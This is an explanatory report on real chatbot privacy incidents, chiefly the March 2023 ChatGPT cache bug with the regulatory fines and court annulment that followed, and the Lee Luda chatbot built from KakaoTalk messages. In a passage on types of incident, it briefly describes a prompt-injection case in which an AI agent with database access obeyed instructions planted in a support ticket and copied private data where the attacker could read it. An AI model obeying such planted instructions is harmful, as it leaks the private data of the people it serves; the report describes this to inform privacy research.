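# Real-world privacy incidents involving AI chatbots and generative AI

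## How chatbots expose private information and how cases come to light

An AI chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most current ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, write their answers with a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast amount of text which words are likely to come next. In the three best-known cases, private information leaked from a chatbot service or was improperly put into one in different ways. In March 2023, a software bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. In South Korea, the company Scatter Lab built a chatbot called Lee Luda from private messages on the messaging service KakaoTalk, and users reported that it repeated names and addresses. According to press reports from 2023, Samsung engineers pasted confidential company material into ChatGPT.

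All three count as privacy incidents in the broad sense that personal or confidential information reached someone who should not have had it, or somebody used it without a valid basis. The ChatGPT bug exposed personal data (information relating to an identifiable person) to other people. Lee Luda raises the issue of consent, because a company built a product from messages people had written to friends and partners. That would have been a problem even if the chatbot had never revealed an address. The Samsung case concerns company secrets. Source code can be highly confidential without relating to any person, and privacy law may then not apply to it.

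### The path of a message

A user might ask a chatbot to improve an email to a doctor and paste in a draft containing a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis. Whatever a user types, pastes or uploads is a prompt, and it can include private details the chatbot doesn't need, such as the name and date of birth in this email. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes how ten computer science students worked through such tasks on a simulated ChatGPT page. The students mostly concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy, but they took more steps to protect sensitive details when a panel highlighted them before the prompt was sent. Ten students handling invented data provide little basis for claims about the public, though their behaviour is easy to recognise. Other software can also read the page. Some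 browser extensions collect what users type, and a website may carry third-party trackers, which record what visitors do and send it to another company.

The message then travels to the provider's servers, where it joins an account record that may hold an email address, payment details and a location. The security firm Surfshark checked ten chatbots against a list of 35 kinds of data and found that Meta AI and Google Gemini collected the most, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). Such a large store of data attracts attackers, and sometimes the provider leaves it publicly accessible. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) lists several examples from 2025. In January the security company Wiz found an open database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat history and secret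 keys. In February a breach at OmniGPT compromised more than 34 million user messages. The ChatGPT bug also occurred at this step, although no attacker was involved.

A chatbot conversation remains at risk of exposure for as long as the provider keeps it. According to Mireshghallah and Li, in September 2025 Google kept Gemini activity for 18 months by default. Anthropic was moving to keep consumers' conversations for five years if they allowed training on them and 30 days if they refused. OpenAI kept a copy of ChatGPT's "Temporary Chat" conversations for up to 30 days. Deletion also has exceptions. Anthropic could keep prompts flagged by its safety filters for up to two years. In May 2025, a US federal court hearing the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve consumer conversations even if the users, who were not parties to the case, had deleted them.

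Employees or contractors may read what people send to a chatbot. Google tells Gemini users that human reviewers read and annotate some conversations, and it kept reviewed conversations for up to three years even if the user deleted the original. Review helps a company find abuse and errors, but the writer of an email shared with a chatbot probably did not expect a stranger to read it.

The provider may also add the message to its training data, the material from which a model learns. By September 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all used consumer conversations for training unless the user opted out, with some exceptions for paying customers and much firmer protection for businesses. Under OpenAI's terms, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer could still allow the whole conversation to be used for training, even if the user had opted out. Whether such a default counts as valid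 permission is a legal question. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data, typically a contract, consent or a "legitimate interest". *User Privacy and Large Language Models* summarises work by legal scholars who conclude that this requirement applies even to personal data that companies copy from public web pages.

Training also creates a risk of memorisation, in which a model reproduces passages from its training data. Mireshghallah and Li think this risk is overstated for the enormous web datasets on which models first train, especially for passages that occur there fewer than four times. They take it more seriously in fine-tuning, a later round in which the model trains repeatedly on a smaller set of examples. They cite research that found memorisation rates of 0–5% before fine-tuning and 60–75% after it. Users' conversations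 are commonly added during fine-tuning, so the lower risk in the first stage is only limited reassurance for the writer of the email.

Finally, users may share a conversation themselves. Many chatbots can create a share link, a web address where others can read the conversation. A user who sends the link to one colleague may not realise that search engines can also find the page, as they did with shared conversations from Google's Bard in 2023 and from ChatGPT and Grok in 2025.

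### Five types of incident, and what researchers study

Mireshghallah and Li sort incidents by the model's role in them and examine which types academic researchers study. They collected papers from eight leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and computer security between 2016 and 2025, then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to pick out those on AI privacy and assign each to a type. GPT-4.1 identified 1,322 such papers, and its choice of type matched a human reader's for 96% of a sample of 50.

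| Type of incident | What happens | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage | A model reproduces personal details from its training data | 48.4% |
| Direct chat leakage | Conversations get out through a provider's security failure, or through terms and settings that users did not understand | 43.6% |
| Indirect chat and context leakage | A chatbot with access to files, email or databases passes their contents to an outsider | 2.0% |
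| Indirect attribute inference | Someone uses a model to deduce an unstated fact, such as where a photograph was taken | 5.8% |
| Direct attribute aggregation | Someone uses a model to gather scattered public facts about a person | 0.2% |

The less studied types also occur in practice. In one case of context leakage, a malicious user planted instructions in a support ticket. An AI agent with privileged access to the company's database read the ticket, followed the instructions and copied private data into the ticket, where the attacker could see it. Mireshghallah and Li give an example of aggregation in which ChatGPT's "deep research" feature found the name of someone's cat in a comment buried in a web page's code. Pets' names are common answers to password-recovery questions. Only two or three papers in ten years, a share of 0.2%, dealt with that kind of search.

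Mireshghallah and Li conclude that research is badly mismatched with the harm. They have a good case for training data leakage, which almost half the papers address but few of the prominent incidents illustrate. The case is less clear for direct chat leakage, which includes the ChatGPT bug, the open DeepSeek database and the searchable share links. It receives 43.6% of the papers, which looks proportionate, but most of those papers develop ways to avoid giving readable data to a central company, such as computing on encrypted text or training on users' own devices. The large chatbot services generally don't work that way, so much of this research doesn't apply to them, and encryption doesn't help a user who misreads a share button. Mireshghallah and Li also counted papers but not incidents, so their view of which harms are most pressing rests on chosen examples.

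### What the incident databases contain

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), first posted in May, counted 499 incidents in which generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, audio or video, was at fault. The researchers merged the AI Incident Database (AIID) with the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) and removed duplicates. Both are public collections that accept submissions and have people review them. The researchers left out a third collection, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), because software compiles it automatically and its definition of an incident is wider.

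Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement. For each incident they recorded the kind of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst case.

Privacy and security harms appear 47 times across the 499 incidents. One incident could involve two such harms, so they affect at most 9.4% of incidents, or at most about 7% if the 11 cyberattacks are excluded. The largest remaining group, with 19 entries, concerns people who weren't told how a company was using their data, or whose data a company used for a new purpose without consent. Ten entries involve disclosure of personal information. The privacy entries are not all chatbot leaks. Li and Bickersteth's slides on the study, *Existing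 Risks of Generative AI*, give the example of OpenAI transcribing more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train a model.

The percentage also depends heavily on what counts as a privacy violation. Li and colleagues took their privacy labels from the taxonomy in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 321 privacy incidents, from facial recognition to chatbots, in the AIAAIC repository as of August 2023. That paper treated deepfake pornography as a privacy violation, but Li and colleagues classed sexualised images as psychological harm. They classed impersonation, the most frequent harm in their data with 108 entries, as loss of autonomy. If they had used the earlier paper's definition, privacy would have been among their largest categories.

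Some privacy cases in the databases are also not labeled as such. Lee and colleagues started with 364 cases that the repository had tagged as privacy issues and kept 310. They then checked a random tenth of the untagged cases (69) and found privacy risks in 11. If that proportion held for all the untagged cases, the repository contained about a hundred privacy cases that a search by tag would not find.

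### Why the counts give no rate

Even with perfect labels, these collections could not measure how often chatbots leak private information, because both depend on the press. Journalists favour what is surprising or controversial, and only a very small fraction of what they report reaches the AIID, nearly all of it in English, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). In the AIAAIC data that *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined, 46.9% of incidents came from the United States and 5.9% from China. Bursts of public interest in AI also bring in more reports, while incidents that have become routine may go unreported, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out. Li and colleagues note that employees who use AI at work without permission have reason to conceal it, so cases like Samsung's are probably far more common than the record suggests.

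Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three quantities that a raw count runs together. In simplified form:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of those events that anyone records

A count can therefore rise while a product becomes safer. In their worked example, the researchers estimate that conversations in which US users raised suicide or self-harm with a chatbot rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with a harmful or inadequate reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that went wrong therefore fell from 60% to about a third, while matching entries in the AIID rose from two to 12. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own users to all chatbots, and under the researchers' own model there was only a 59% probability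 that use was growing while harm per use fell. A similar rate can't be calculated from a list of privacy incidents alone, because the list doesn't include the number of conversations that passed without an incident.

### Four kinds of evidence

Most of what can be known about chatbot privacy comes from individual cases, each only as reliable as its source. A company's own account is often the most detailed, because only the company can see its logs, but the company decides whether to publish it and what to include. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 AI incidents of all kinds from three databases, up to September 2026, and could match 1,901 of them to the filings that companies must make to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported 33 of those 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in the filings. This figure may understate disclosure, since the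 filings are meant for investors and a company might well describe a leak on its website instead. It also excludes privately held firms such as OpenAI. Still, it gives little reason to expect companies to disclose their failures voluntarily.

Official findings carry more weight, because a regulator or court can demand documents and hear the company's reply. But they are narrow. An authority decides whether someone broke a particular law in a particular place, often long after the event, and an appeal may overturn the decision. New reporting duties will add little to the public record. The EU's AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents to authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues observe that the authorities have no mandate to publish the reports.

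Press reports are faster and cover events that no regulator has examined, including many that companies would rather not discuss. But reporters often rely on unnamed sources or leaked documents, and they seldom have the records that would show exactly what information was exposed or who saw it. Several articles may also repeat one original story, so the number of articles is weak evidence that the story is accurate.

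In outside measurement, researchers test a service themselves, for instance by collecting public share links or recording what a chatbot's website sends to other companies. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), for example, measures how chatbot sites expose users' content and identity. Others can repeat such tests, so this evidence is the easiest to check. But researchers see the service only from outside and only on the days they test it. They can record that a page sent a user's data to an advertising company, but not what the company did with it.

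## The March 2023 ChatGPT bug: OpenAI's account and the regulators' response

On Monday, March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users were seeing the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. That Friday, the company published a technical post-mortem with the more serious finding that the same bug might have shown some paying subscribers' names, addresses and partial card details to other subscribers. Most public knowledge of the incident comes from that post. Regulators later supplied some of the numbers it lacked, and outsiders can check part of its explanation against the public records of the software involved.

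### How one user's data reached another

OpenAI kept copies of user information, such as account details, in a cache (a fast temporary store) so that ChatGPT's servers did not have to search the main database each time a user did something on the site. The cache ran on open-source software called Redis, and the servers communicated with it through redis-py, an open-source code library.

The library kept a shared pool of open connections to the cache. It lent a connection to each request and took it back afterwards. According to OpenAI, each connection behaved like two queues, with requests going into one and replies coming out of the other. Only the order of the queues matched a reply to its request. Suppose that user A opens the account page:

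1. The server borrows a connection and sends a request for A's details.
2. Something cancels A's request before the server has read the reply.
3. The cache answers anyway. A's details wait unread in the connection, which goes back into the pool.
4. User B opens the same page. The server borrows that connection and asks for B's details.
5. The server takes the first reply in the queue, which is A's, and shows it to B.

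The reply with B's details is now left over, and the next person whose request uses the connection may receive it. *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), calls this an "off-by-one" fault.

Most of these mix-ups exposed no data. If the server needed a list of conversations but got a payment record, it could not use the reply, so B saw an error and had to try again. The leftover reply looked valid only if it was the same type of data that B had requested. Many users would run into the problem only if cancelled requests were common. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a server change that inadvertently caused a spike in cancellations.

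The public record of redis-py supports this explanation. GitHub issue 2665, *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open*, includes a short script by the developer drago-balto that reproduces the fault. The script stores two values in Redis and slows the connection by 0.1 seconds in each direction. It then requests the first value, cancels that request after 0.05 seconds and requests the second value. In redis-py 4.5.3, the script kept using the same connection even though the first reply might still be waiting in it.

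The intended fix in version 4.5.3 protected only "pipeline" operations, in which a program sends several commands as a batch, and drago-balto found that single commands were still vulnerable. A second entry, CVE-2023-28859, later appeared in the vulnerability database. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Redis package* attributes it to the incomplete first fix. The library's maintainers then released a broader fix.

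OpenAI had therefore announced that the bug was patched while the public version of redis-py was still only partly fixed. ChatGPT may have been safe by then, because OpenAI had added a check that cached data belonged to the user requesting it. A bug in the open-source library did mix up the replies, as OpenAI said, but OpenAI's own change triggered the leak, and its servers had been passing on replies without checking whose they were. By December 2022, developers were already discussing a closely related flaw on GitHub, under the title *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection*.

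### What the bug exposed

Some users saw the titles of another active user's conversations. They may also have seen the first message of a conversation the other user had just started, if both were active around the same time. For subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, the bug could also have exposed their first and last name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. OpenAI said the bug never exposed full card numbers.

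According to OpenAI's post, someone else may have been able to see payment-related information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time on March 20. OpenAI did not publish the number of people this represented.

The 1.2% figure covers subscribers whose data may have been exposed, whether or not anyone saw it. Someone's data was revealed only if, during the nine hours, another subscriber opened a subscription confirmation email that the system had sent to the wrong person, or clicked through to "Manage my subscription" and received someone else's details. OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data was actually revealed was "extremely low", but gave no estimate. It also said that both kinds of exposure might have occurred before March 20, although it had not confirmed any such cases.

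The figure does not cover chat titles, and OpenAI's post contains no estimate of how many people had theirs shown to strangers, even though users noticed this part of the leak first. For many people, the title of a conversation about an illness or a divorce would be more sensitive than the last four digits of a card.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, fined OpenAI in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). According to that decision, a user reported the problem at 7:50 a.m. Pacific time, almost seven hours after the server change. OpenAI's post doesn't mention this report. The decision also states that 440 users in Italy were potentially affected.

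On other points the decision is less reliable than the company's post. The Garante concluded that the incident had affected only a small percentage of paying users, which is true of the payment details but leaves out the exposed conversation titles. It also said the fault had duplicated pairs of prompts and answers and sent them to other users' queues. That would mean the contents of conversations had leaked, whereas OpenAI acknowledged exposing only titles and possibly first messages. The published decision does not resolve the difference, and the authority removed some technical details and much of OpenAI's defence from it.

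OpenAI's post shows how useful a company's own account can be. Only OpenAI could have traced the fault to a spike in cancelled requests at 1 a.m., and its explanation was specific enough for other developers to test. But they could test only how the library behaved. They could not check the number of people affected or the belief that few had seen anything, because both depended on OpenAI's own logs.

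### Italy's ban and fine

The Garante learned of the leak from press reports. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended access to ChatGPT there. The leak prompted the order, but the authority also objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, appeared to have no legal basis for training on it, and had no way of checking users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about people. On April 11, the authority agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, and the service returned at the end of the month.

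The formal dispute over the leak was about whom OpenAI should have notified. Under the GDPR, a company that discovers a breach of personal data must notify the competent authority, where feasible within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI notified the Irish authority on March 23, within the limit, and included the number of people potentially affected in each EU country. OpenAI argued that it had been about to set up an Irish subsidiary and had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would share the information with the other authorities.

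The Garante rejected this defence. The GDPR's one-stop-shop rule gives the lead on a company's cross-border cases to the authority of the country where the company has its main EU establishment. On March 23, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, and its Irish subsidiary did not legally exist until the following day. The company therefore had to notify the authority of every EU country with affected users. The Garante's reading of the rule seems sound, though the mistake probably did users little harm, since OpenAI emailed those potentially affected on March 24.

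The authority took a similar view of the seriousness of the offence. It fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, made up of three amounts:

| Charge | Fine | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No documented legal basis for training, poor transparency and no age checks | €9,000,000 | 60.0% |
| Failure to carry out a public information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 | 37.9% |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach | €320,000 | 2.1% |

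The Garante fined OpenAI €320,000 for failing to report the leak. It rated this failure as low in gravity because few Italians may have been affected, the exposed data was ordinary and OpenAI had responded quickly. The fine over the information campaign was almost 18 times as large. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two daily papers, although the order required it to agree the content with the authority first. None of the charges concerned the security of ChatGPT's systems, so the Garante did not fine OpenAI for the leak itself.

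### Why a court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision, and on March 18, 2026, a court in Rome annulled it in full because the Garante had lost the power to decide the case. The Garante had opened formal proceedings on January 26, 2024. Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment on February 15, and the Garante did not issue the fine until November.

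The Garante held that it could still punish infringements that had ended by February 15. It considered the failure to notify complete on March 23, 2023, when the 72-hour deadline passed. It had sent Ireland the part of the case it considered ongoing, which concerned ChatGPT's false statements about people.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, if a company sets up its main EU establishment during a case, the case moves to that country's authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing infringements. The judge replied that the opinion describes its subject as "mainly" such infringements, so it could also cover others. The judge also objected that the Garante's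 approach would require a court to examine the nature of an offence before deciding who could investigate it. Other European authorities with open cases against OpenAI had already passed their files to Ireland.

The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. It did not decide whether the company should have notified Italy of the leak, or whether the company had a legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data.

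Lawyers disagree about what happens to those questions. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), presumes that the Irish authority will take them up. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that it can. They argue that an authority leads a case because the company is established in its country, and that OpenAI's conduct at the launch of ChatGPT was over before it had an Irish establishment. They warn that other companies could escape in the same way. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all of those cases by establishing itself in the EU before they were decided.

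Their doubt applies especially to the notification charge. The deadline passed the day before OpenAI Ireland came into existence, so the Irish authority would have to claim jurisdiction over an offence that predates the subsidiary. It would also have to decide whether OpenAI had broken the law by notifying only the Irish authority. The court held that the Garante should have transferred the case, but did not explain how Ireland could punish conduct from before the subsidiary existed.

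The judgment may not be final. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, when the full reasoning appeared. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment and lists no appeal or Irish decision. The only known Irish action on the leak itself is an April 2023 request for information, which OpenAI answered two weeks later.

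The temporary ban had more effect than the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that within weeks of the ban, OpenAI had published a privacy notice about training, given people a way to object to the use of their data and introduced an age check. By March 2026 no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

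### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) dealt with the bug much faster and more narrowly. In July 2023 it announced that the leak had affected 687 users in South Korea and fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, then roughly $2,800, for failing to report it within 24 hours of learning of it. Italy's regulator also faulted OpenAI for failing to report the bug. The South Korean fine was far smaller than the PIPC's earlier one over Lee Luda. The two national counts, 440 and 687, cover people whose data may have been exposed and do not add up to a worldwide total.

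In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset, according to PPC Land (2026). This broader finding concerns how OpenAI obtained data and does not depend on the March 2023 leak.

### Was it an AI incident?

One objection to including this case among AI incidents is that no AI model caused it. The same fault in redis-py could have mixed up customers' data at an online shop, and OpenAI fixed it with ordinary web engineering. *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also lists the flaw's severity as "low", at 3.7 out of 10.

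The objection is correct about what caused the leak. The leak is not evidence that language models memorise what users tell them, and research on memorisation would not have prevented it. The incident therefore does not belong in a count of AI model failures.

The March 2023 bug was a chatbot privacy incident even though the model worked normally throughout. Someone deciding whether to tell a chatbot about a medical problem needs to know every way the conversation could reach a stranger, including through faults in the surrounding website. The severity score doesn't measure that risk because it rates the library's flaw in general, while the harm depends on what a particular company keeps in its cache. A shop's order history can be revealing too, but people explain their problems to a chatbot in their own words, and the titles in the chat history summarise what they asked about. ChatGPT had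 also grown very quickly. OpenAI told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023, and by March ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy alone.

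## Lee Luda: what South Korea's regulator and court found

Lee Luda could show strangers other people's private messages while working as its developer intended, whereas ChatGPT exposed private data because of a bug. Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, launched the chatbot on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020. The chatbot, whose name is also written as Iruda in English, had the character of a 20-year-old student. According to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021), it attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021 amid complaints about its offensive remarks on sexual minorities.

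Scatter Lab built Luda with data from two of its earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love. People submitted their KakaoTalk conversations to the apps, which analysed them for signs of how a relationship was going. Kim, in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*, reported that the company's dating-advice app had 2.3 million downloads in South Korea. Scatter Lab had advertised its collection of 10 billion KakaoTalk conversations as a resource for its AI technology, but Kim found that users did not know their own messages were going into AI products.

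### Two uses of the same messages

*South Korea*, a summary of the official findings by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes two uses of the messages. Scatter Lab trained the AI model behind Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from around 600,000 users, without trying to delete or encrypt the names, mobile phone numbers and addresses in them. It also built a response database of about 100 million messages by women in their twenties, from which the chatbot could pick a reply instead of composing one.

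Suppose that someone asks Luda where it lives:

1. The question reaches the model, which Scatter Lab has trained on the 9.4 billion messages.
2. The model selects a suitable reply from the 100 million in the response database.
3. Luda sends that reply, which a real woman once typed to someone she knew.

If the woman had named her street, a stranger would now read it. The database already contained her sentence, so the model did not need to memorise anything. Luda's case is therefore poor evidence that language models reproduce their training data, although people sometimes cite it that way.

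Scatter Lab could have stopped Luda from sending out addresses by removing them from the database, without retraining the model. But the company would still have lacked permission to use the messages in the database or in training. A chatbot that composes its own replies doesn't send out messages from a database, but it may reproduce text it memorised in training.

Early reports also mislabelled the numbers. *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* (Jo) mentions 600,000 conversations in its opening line, but the rest of the article makes clear that 600,000 is the number of users. Yonhap counted 9.4 billion "conversations", which were single messages or sentences.

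### What users alleged and what the regulator established

On January 11, 2021, Bu reported in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* that users had begun to suspect a leak of personal information. The PIPC, South Korea's privacy regulator, opened an investigation the next day.

Press accounts of the leak differ. Kang, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*, wrote that phone numbers and addresses had appeared in users' conversations with Luda. Kim stated as fact that the chatbot had given out the names, addresses and bank account numbers of the dating app's users. Neither article includes an example that a reader could check.

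The PIPC announced its findings on April 28. It established that Scatter Lab had left names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data, and that Luda answered with real people's messages. But Jo's list of eight violations does not include Luda revealing a particular person's address or bank details to a stranger.

The users' allegation is still plausible. Kang reported that Scatter Lab had selected the 100 million messages in the database from the larger collection, and the PIPC found that the company had not cleaned that collection for training. The claim about bank account numbers has less support, because they are not among the details that the PIPC reportedly found in the training data. It is unknown how often Luda sent out such details, or whether anyone recognised the person concerned. A user who received an address could not tell whose it was or whether it was real.

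The PIPC's investigation could uncover what Scatter Lab had stored in ways that people chatting with Luda could not. They had no way to count the messages in Luda's training data or discover that the company still held the data of people who had closed their accounts. The investigation was less useful to people who wanted to know whether Luda had repeated their own messages, because the PIPC could decide whether the company had broken the law without tracing individual replies.

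The privacy case is also hard to find in the AI Incident Database, which reproduces Yonhap's report on the fine under an incident titled "Korean Chatbot Luda Made Offensive Remarks towards Minority Groups".

### The eight violations

Jo's report on the day of the decision names eight breaches of the Personal Information Protection Act:

| Where | What Scatter Lab did |
|---|---|
| Text At and Science of Love | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
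| Text At and Science of Love | Processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Failed to inform people clearly and obtain their clear consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Kept the data of members who had left |
| Text At and Science of Love | Neither destroyed nor stored separately the data of people inactive for over a year |
| Lee Luda | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
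| Lee Luda | Used KakaoTalk messages for a purpose beyond the one for which it had collected them |
| GitHub | Published messages with information that could identify people |

Five of the eight, including the failure to delete former members' data, concern the older apps and would have been violations even if Scatter Lab had never built a chatbot. Jo does not say whether those members' messages went into Luda, but the company could not have used them if it had deleted them on time.

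The children's data came from all three services. Yonhap gives the PIPC's figures as 48,000 children for Text At, 120,000 for Science of Love and 39,000 for Luda, or 207,000 in total. Some children may have used more than one service, so the actual number of children could be lower. Scatter Lab set no age limit for its apps and did not check users' ages.

### Why "new service development" was not consent

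Scatter Lab said its users had consented. The privacy policies of Text At and Science of Love listed "new service development" among the purposes for collecting data, and the company treated anyone who logged in as having agreed. Luda was a new service, so the clause, read literally, covered it.

The PIPC rejected this argument, and *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021) sets out its reasons. People who logged in to an app that analysed their relationships could hardly have meant to agree to a product that might reveal their conversations to others. The words "new service development" did not let them foresee such a product. This use of their conversations also restricted their control over their own information and exposed them to harm they could not predict.

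Park, a partner at the law firm Shin & Kim, says companies write such vague clauses because they often do not know what they will build from the messages they collect until years later, when it is hard to go back to everyone for permission. That difficulty is real, but it is a weak excuse for Scatter Lab, which could have asked active users again the next time they opened the app and left out the messages of anyone who refused or did not reply. The company would have had less data, but Luda drew its replies from only about 1% as many messages as were used to train it.

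A policy activist at the Korean Progressive Network, a civic group that campaigns for data protection, told Kim that Scatter Lab and Kakao, which faced a separate scandal over location data, did not seem to have mishandled data intentionally. She blamed a lack of rules and awareness. The PIPC's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, acknowledged that even the experts it consulted had disagreed. But the commission decided the case without a new AI law, by applying the existing rule that a company must tell people clearly what it will do with their information and obtain their consent.

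### The messages on GitHub

The best-documented disclosure to outsiders was through GitHub, a website where developers share code, not through the chatbot. Scatter Lab published AI models there, together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, from October 2019 to January 2021. The release began more than a year before Luda's launch. The PIPC found 22 first names and 34 place names in the messages, along with people's gender and their relationship to the person they were writing to, such as friend or lover.

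Summaries of the decision differ on how precise the place names were. Future of Privacy Forum says they excluded districts and neighbourhoods, while Jo and Park both say they were names of districts and neighbourhoods. Park's Korean text is clear on the point, and the more precise version also makes the PIPC's concern easier to understand. A first name alone identifies almost nobody, but an acquaintance might recognise the writer from a first name, a neighbourhood and a remark to a boyfriend.

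The PIPC treated the GitHub messages as pseudonymised, meaning that Scatter Lab had removed or replaced identifying details so that nobody could identify a person without additional information. South Korean law allows some uses of pseudonymised data without consent, but a company that shares such data may not include information that could identify someone. Scatter Lab broke that rule because the messages included names and places.

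Park argues that companies will find the rule very difficult to follow with ordinary conversation. A company can delete the names column from a spreadsheet, but in a chat, a name or an address can appear anywhere, perhaps misspelled or as a nickname, and finding every instance is practically impossible. The small GitHub release still contained about 1.5 names for every 100 messages. At the same rate, a database of 100 million messages would contain about 1.5 million names. The GitHub messages may not have been typical, so this only illustrates how much even a fairly thorough clean-up could leave behind.

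Park suggests that the authorities should punish a company for failing to remove every identifying detail only if it acted deliberately or with gross negligence. That would be reasonable for an overlooked nickname. It would give Scatter Lab less protection, because the PIPC found no attempt to remove or encrypt even the phone numbers in its training data, which are among the easiest details for software to find.

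Park also writes in the introduction that the PIPC faulted Scatter Lab for sharing messages from the response database without pseudonymising them. But in Park's later, detailed account, as in the other summaries, the violation of the pseudonymisation rule concerns GitHub. Park may have conflated the two in the introduction.

### The other person in the conversation

Every KakaoTalk conversation that a user submitted also contained messages from at least one other person, who might never have heard of Scatter Lab and could not have consented by logging in. Kim pointed out at the time that the company had not obtained these people's consent.

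None of the eight violations addresses the people who chatted with the apps' users but did not use the apps themselves. On consent, the PIPC considered what users could have expected when they logged in, and the figure of 600,000 counts only users. If each user had submitted one conversation with a different person who did not use the apps, 1.2 million people would have been affected. The real number could be higher, because people have more than one conversation, or lower, because some couples and friends may both have used the apps.

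Because of this omission, a company building a later product might read the decision to mean that a clearly worded consent form would have made Luda lawful. Users could have consented through such a form, but not on behalf of the people who wrote to them. However, requiring everyone's consent would have made Science of Love almost unworkable, since people used it to find out what someone else's messages meant, presumably often without telling that person. Showing a friend's message to an app for advice is also a much smaller intrusion than storing it for a chatbot to send to strangers. The law could reasonably treat the two differently, but the reported findings do not address the question.

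### The penalties

The PIPC imposed a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million won on Scatter Lab. The total was 103.3 million won (about $92,900 at the time), or about 172 won (15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 users. The commission also ordered the company to correct its practices. Scatter Lab said it felt "a heavy sense of social responsibility", promised to comply and announced restrictions on the use of its services by children under 14.

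The sum was almost 29 times the 3.6 million won that the PIPC later fined OpenAI over the ChatGPT bug, though it looks small for the use of 9.4 billion private messages. OpenAI paid more per person affected. The bug affected 687 users in South Korea, so OpenAI paid about 5,240 won for each of them, some 30 times as much as Scatter Lab. The two penalties were for different offences, and neither measures the harm to an individual.

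### The lawsuit and the 2025 judgment

Users began seeking compensation before the PIPC reached its decision. By the evening of January 21, 2021, 286 people had applied to join a collective lawsuit, according to Kang. Their first concern was evidence. Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab had announced a week earlier that it would destroy Luda's database and conversation model once the official investigations ended.

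The deletion could have made the users' case harder to prove, though many of them would have welcomed it. Without the database, a woman who suspected that Luda had used her messages might never be able to show it. The claimants therefore prepared to ask a court to preserve the 100 million messages in the database and the roughly 10 billion from which Scatter Lab had chosen them. The deletion also would not have removed any copies of the GitHub files that other developers had already downloaded.

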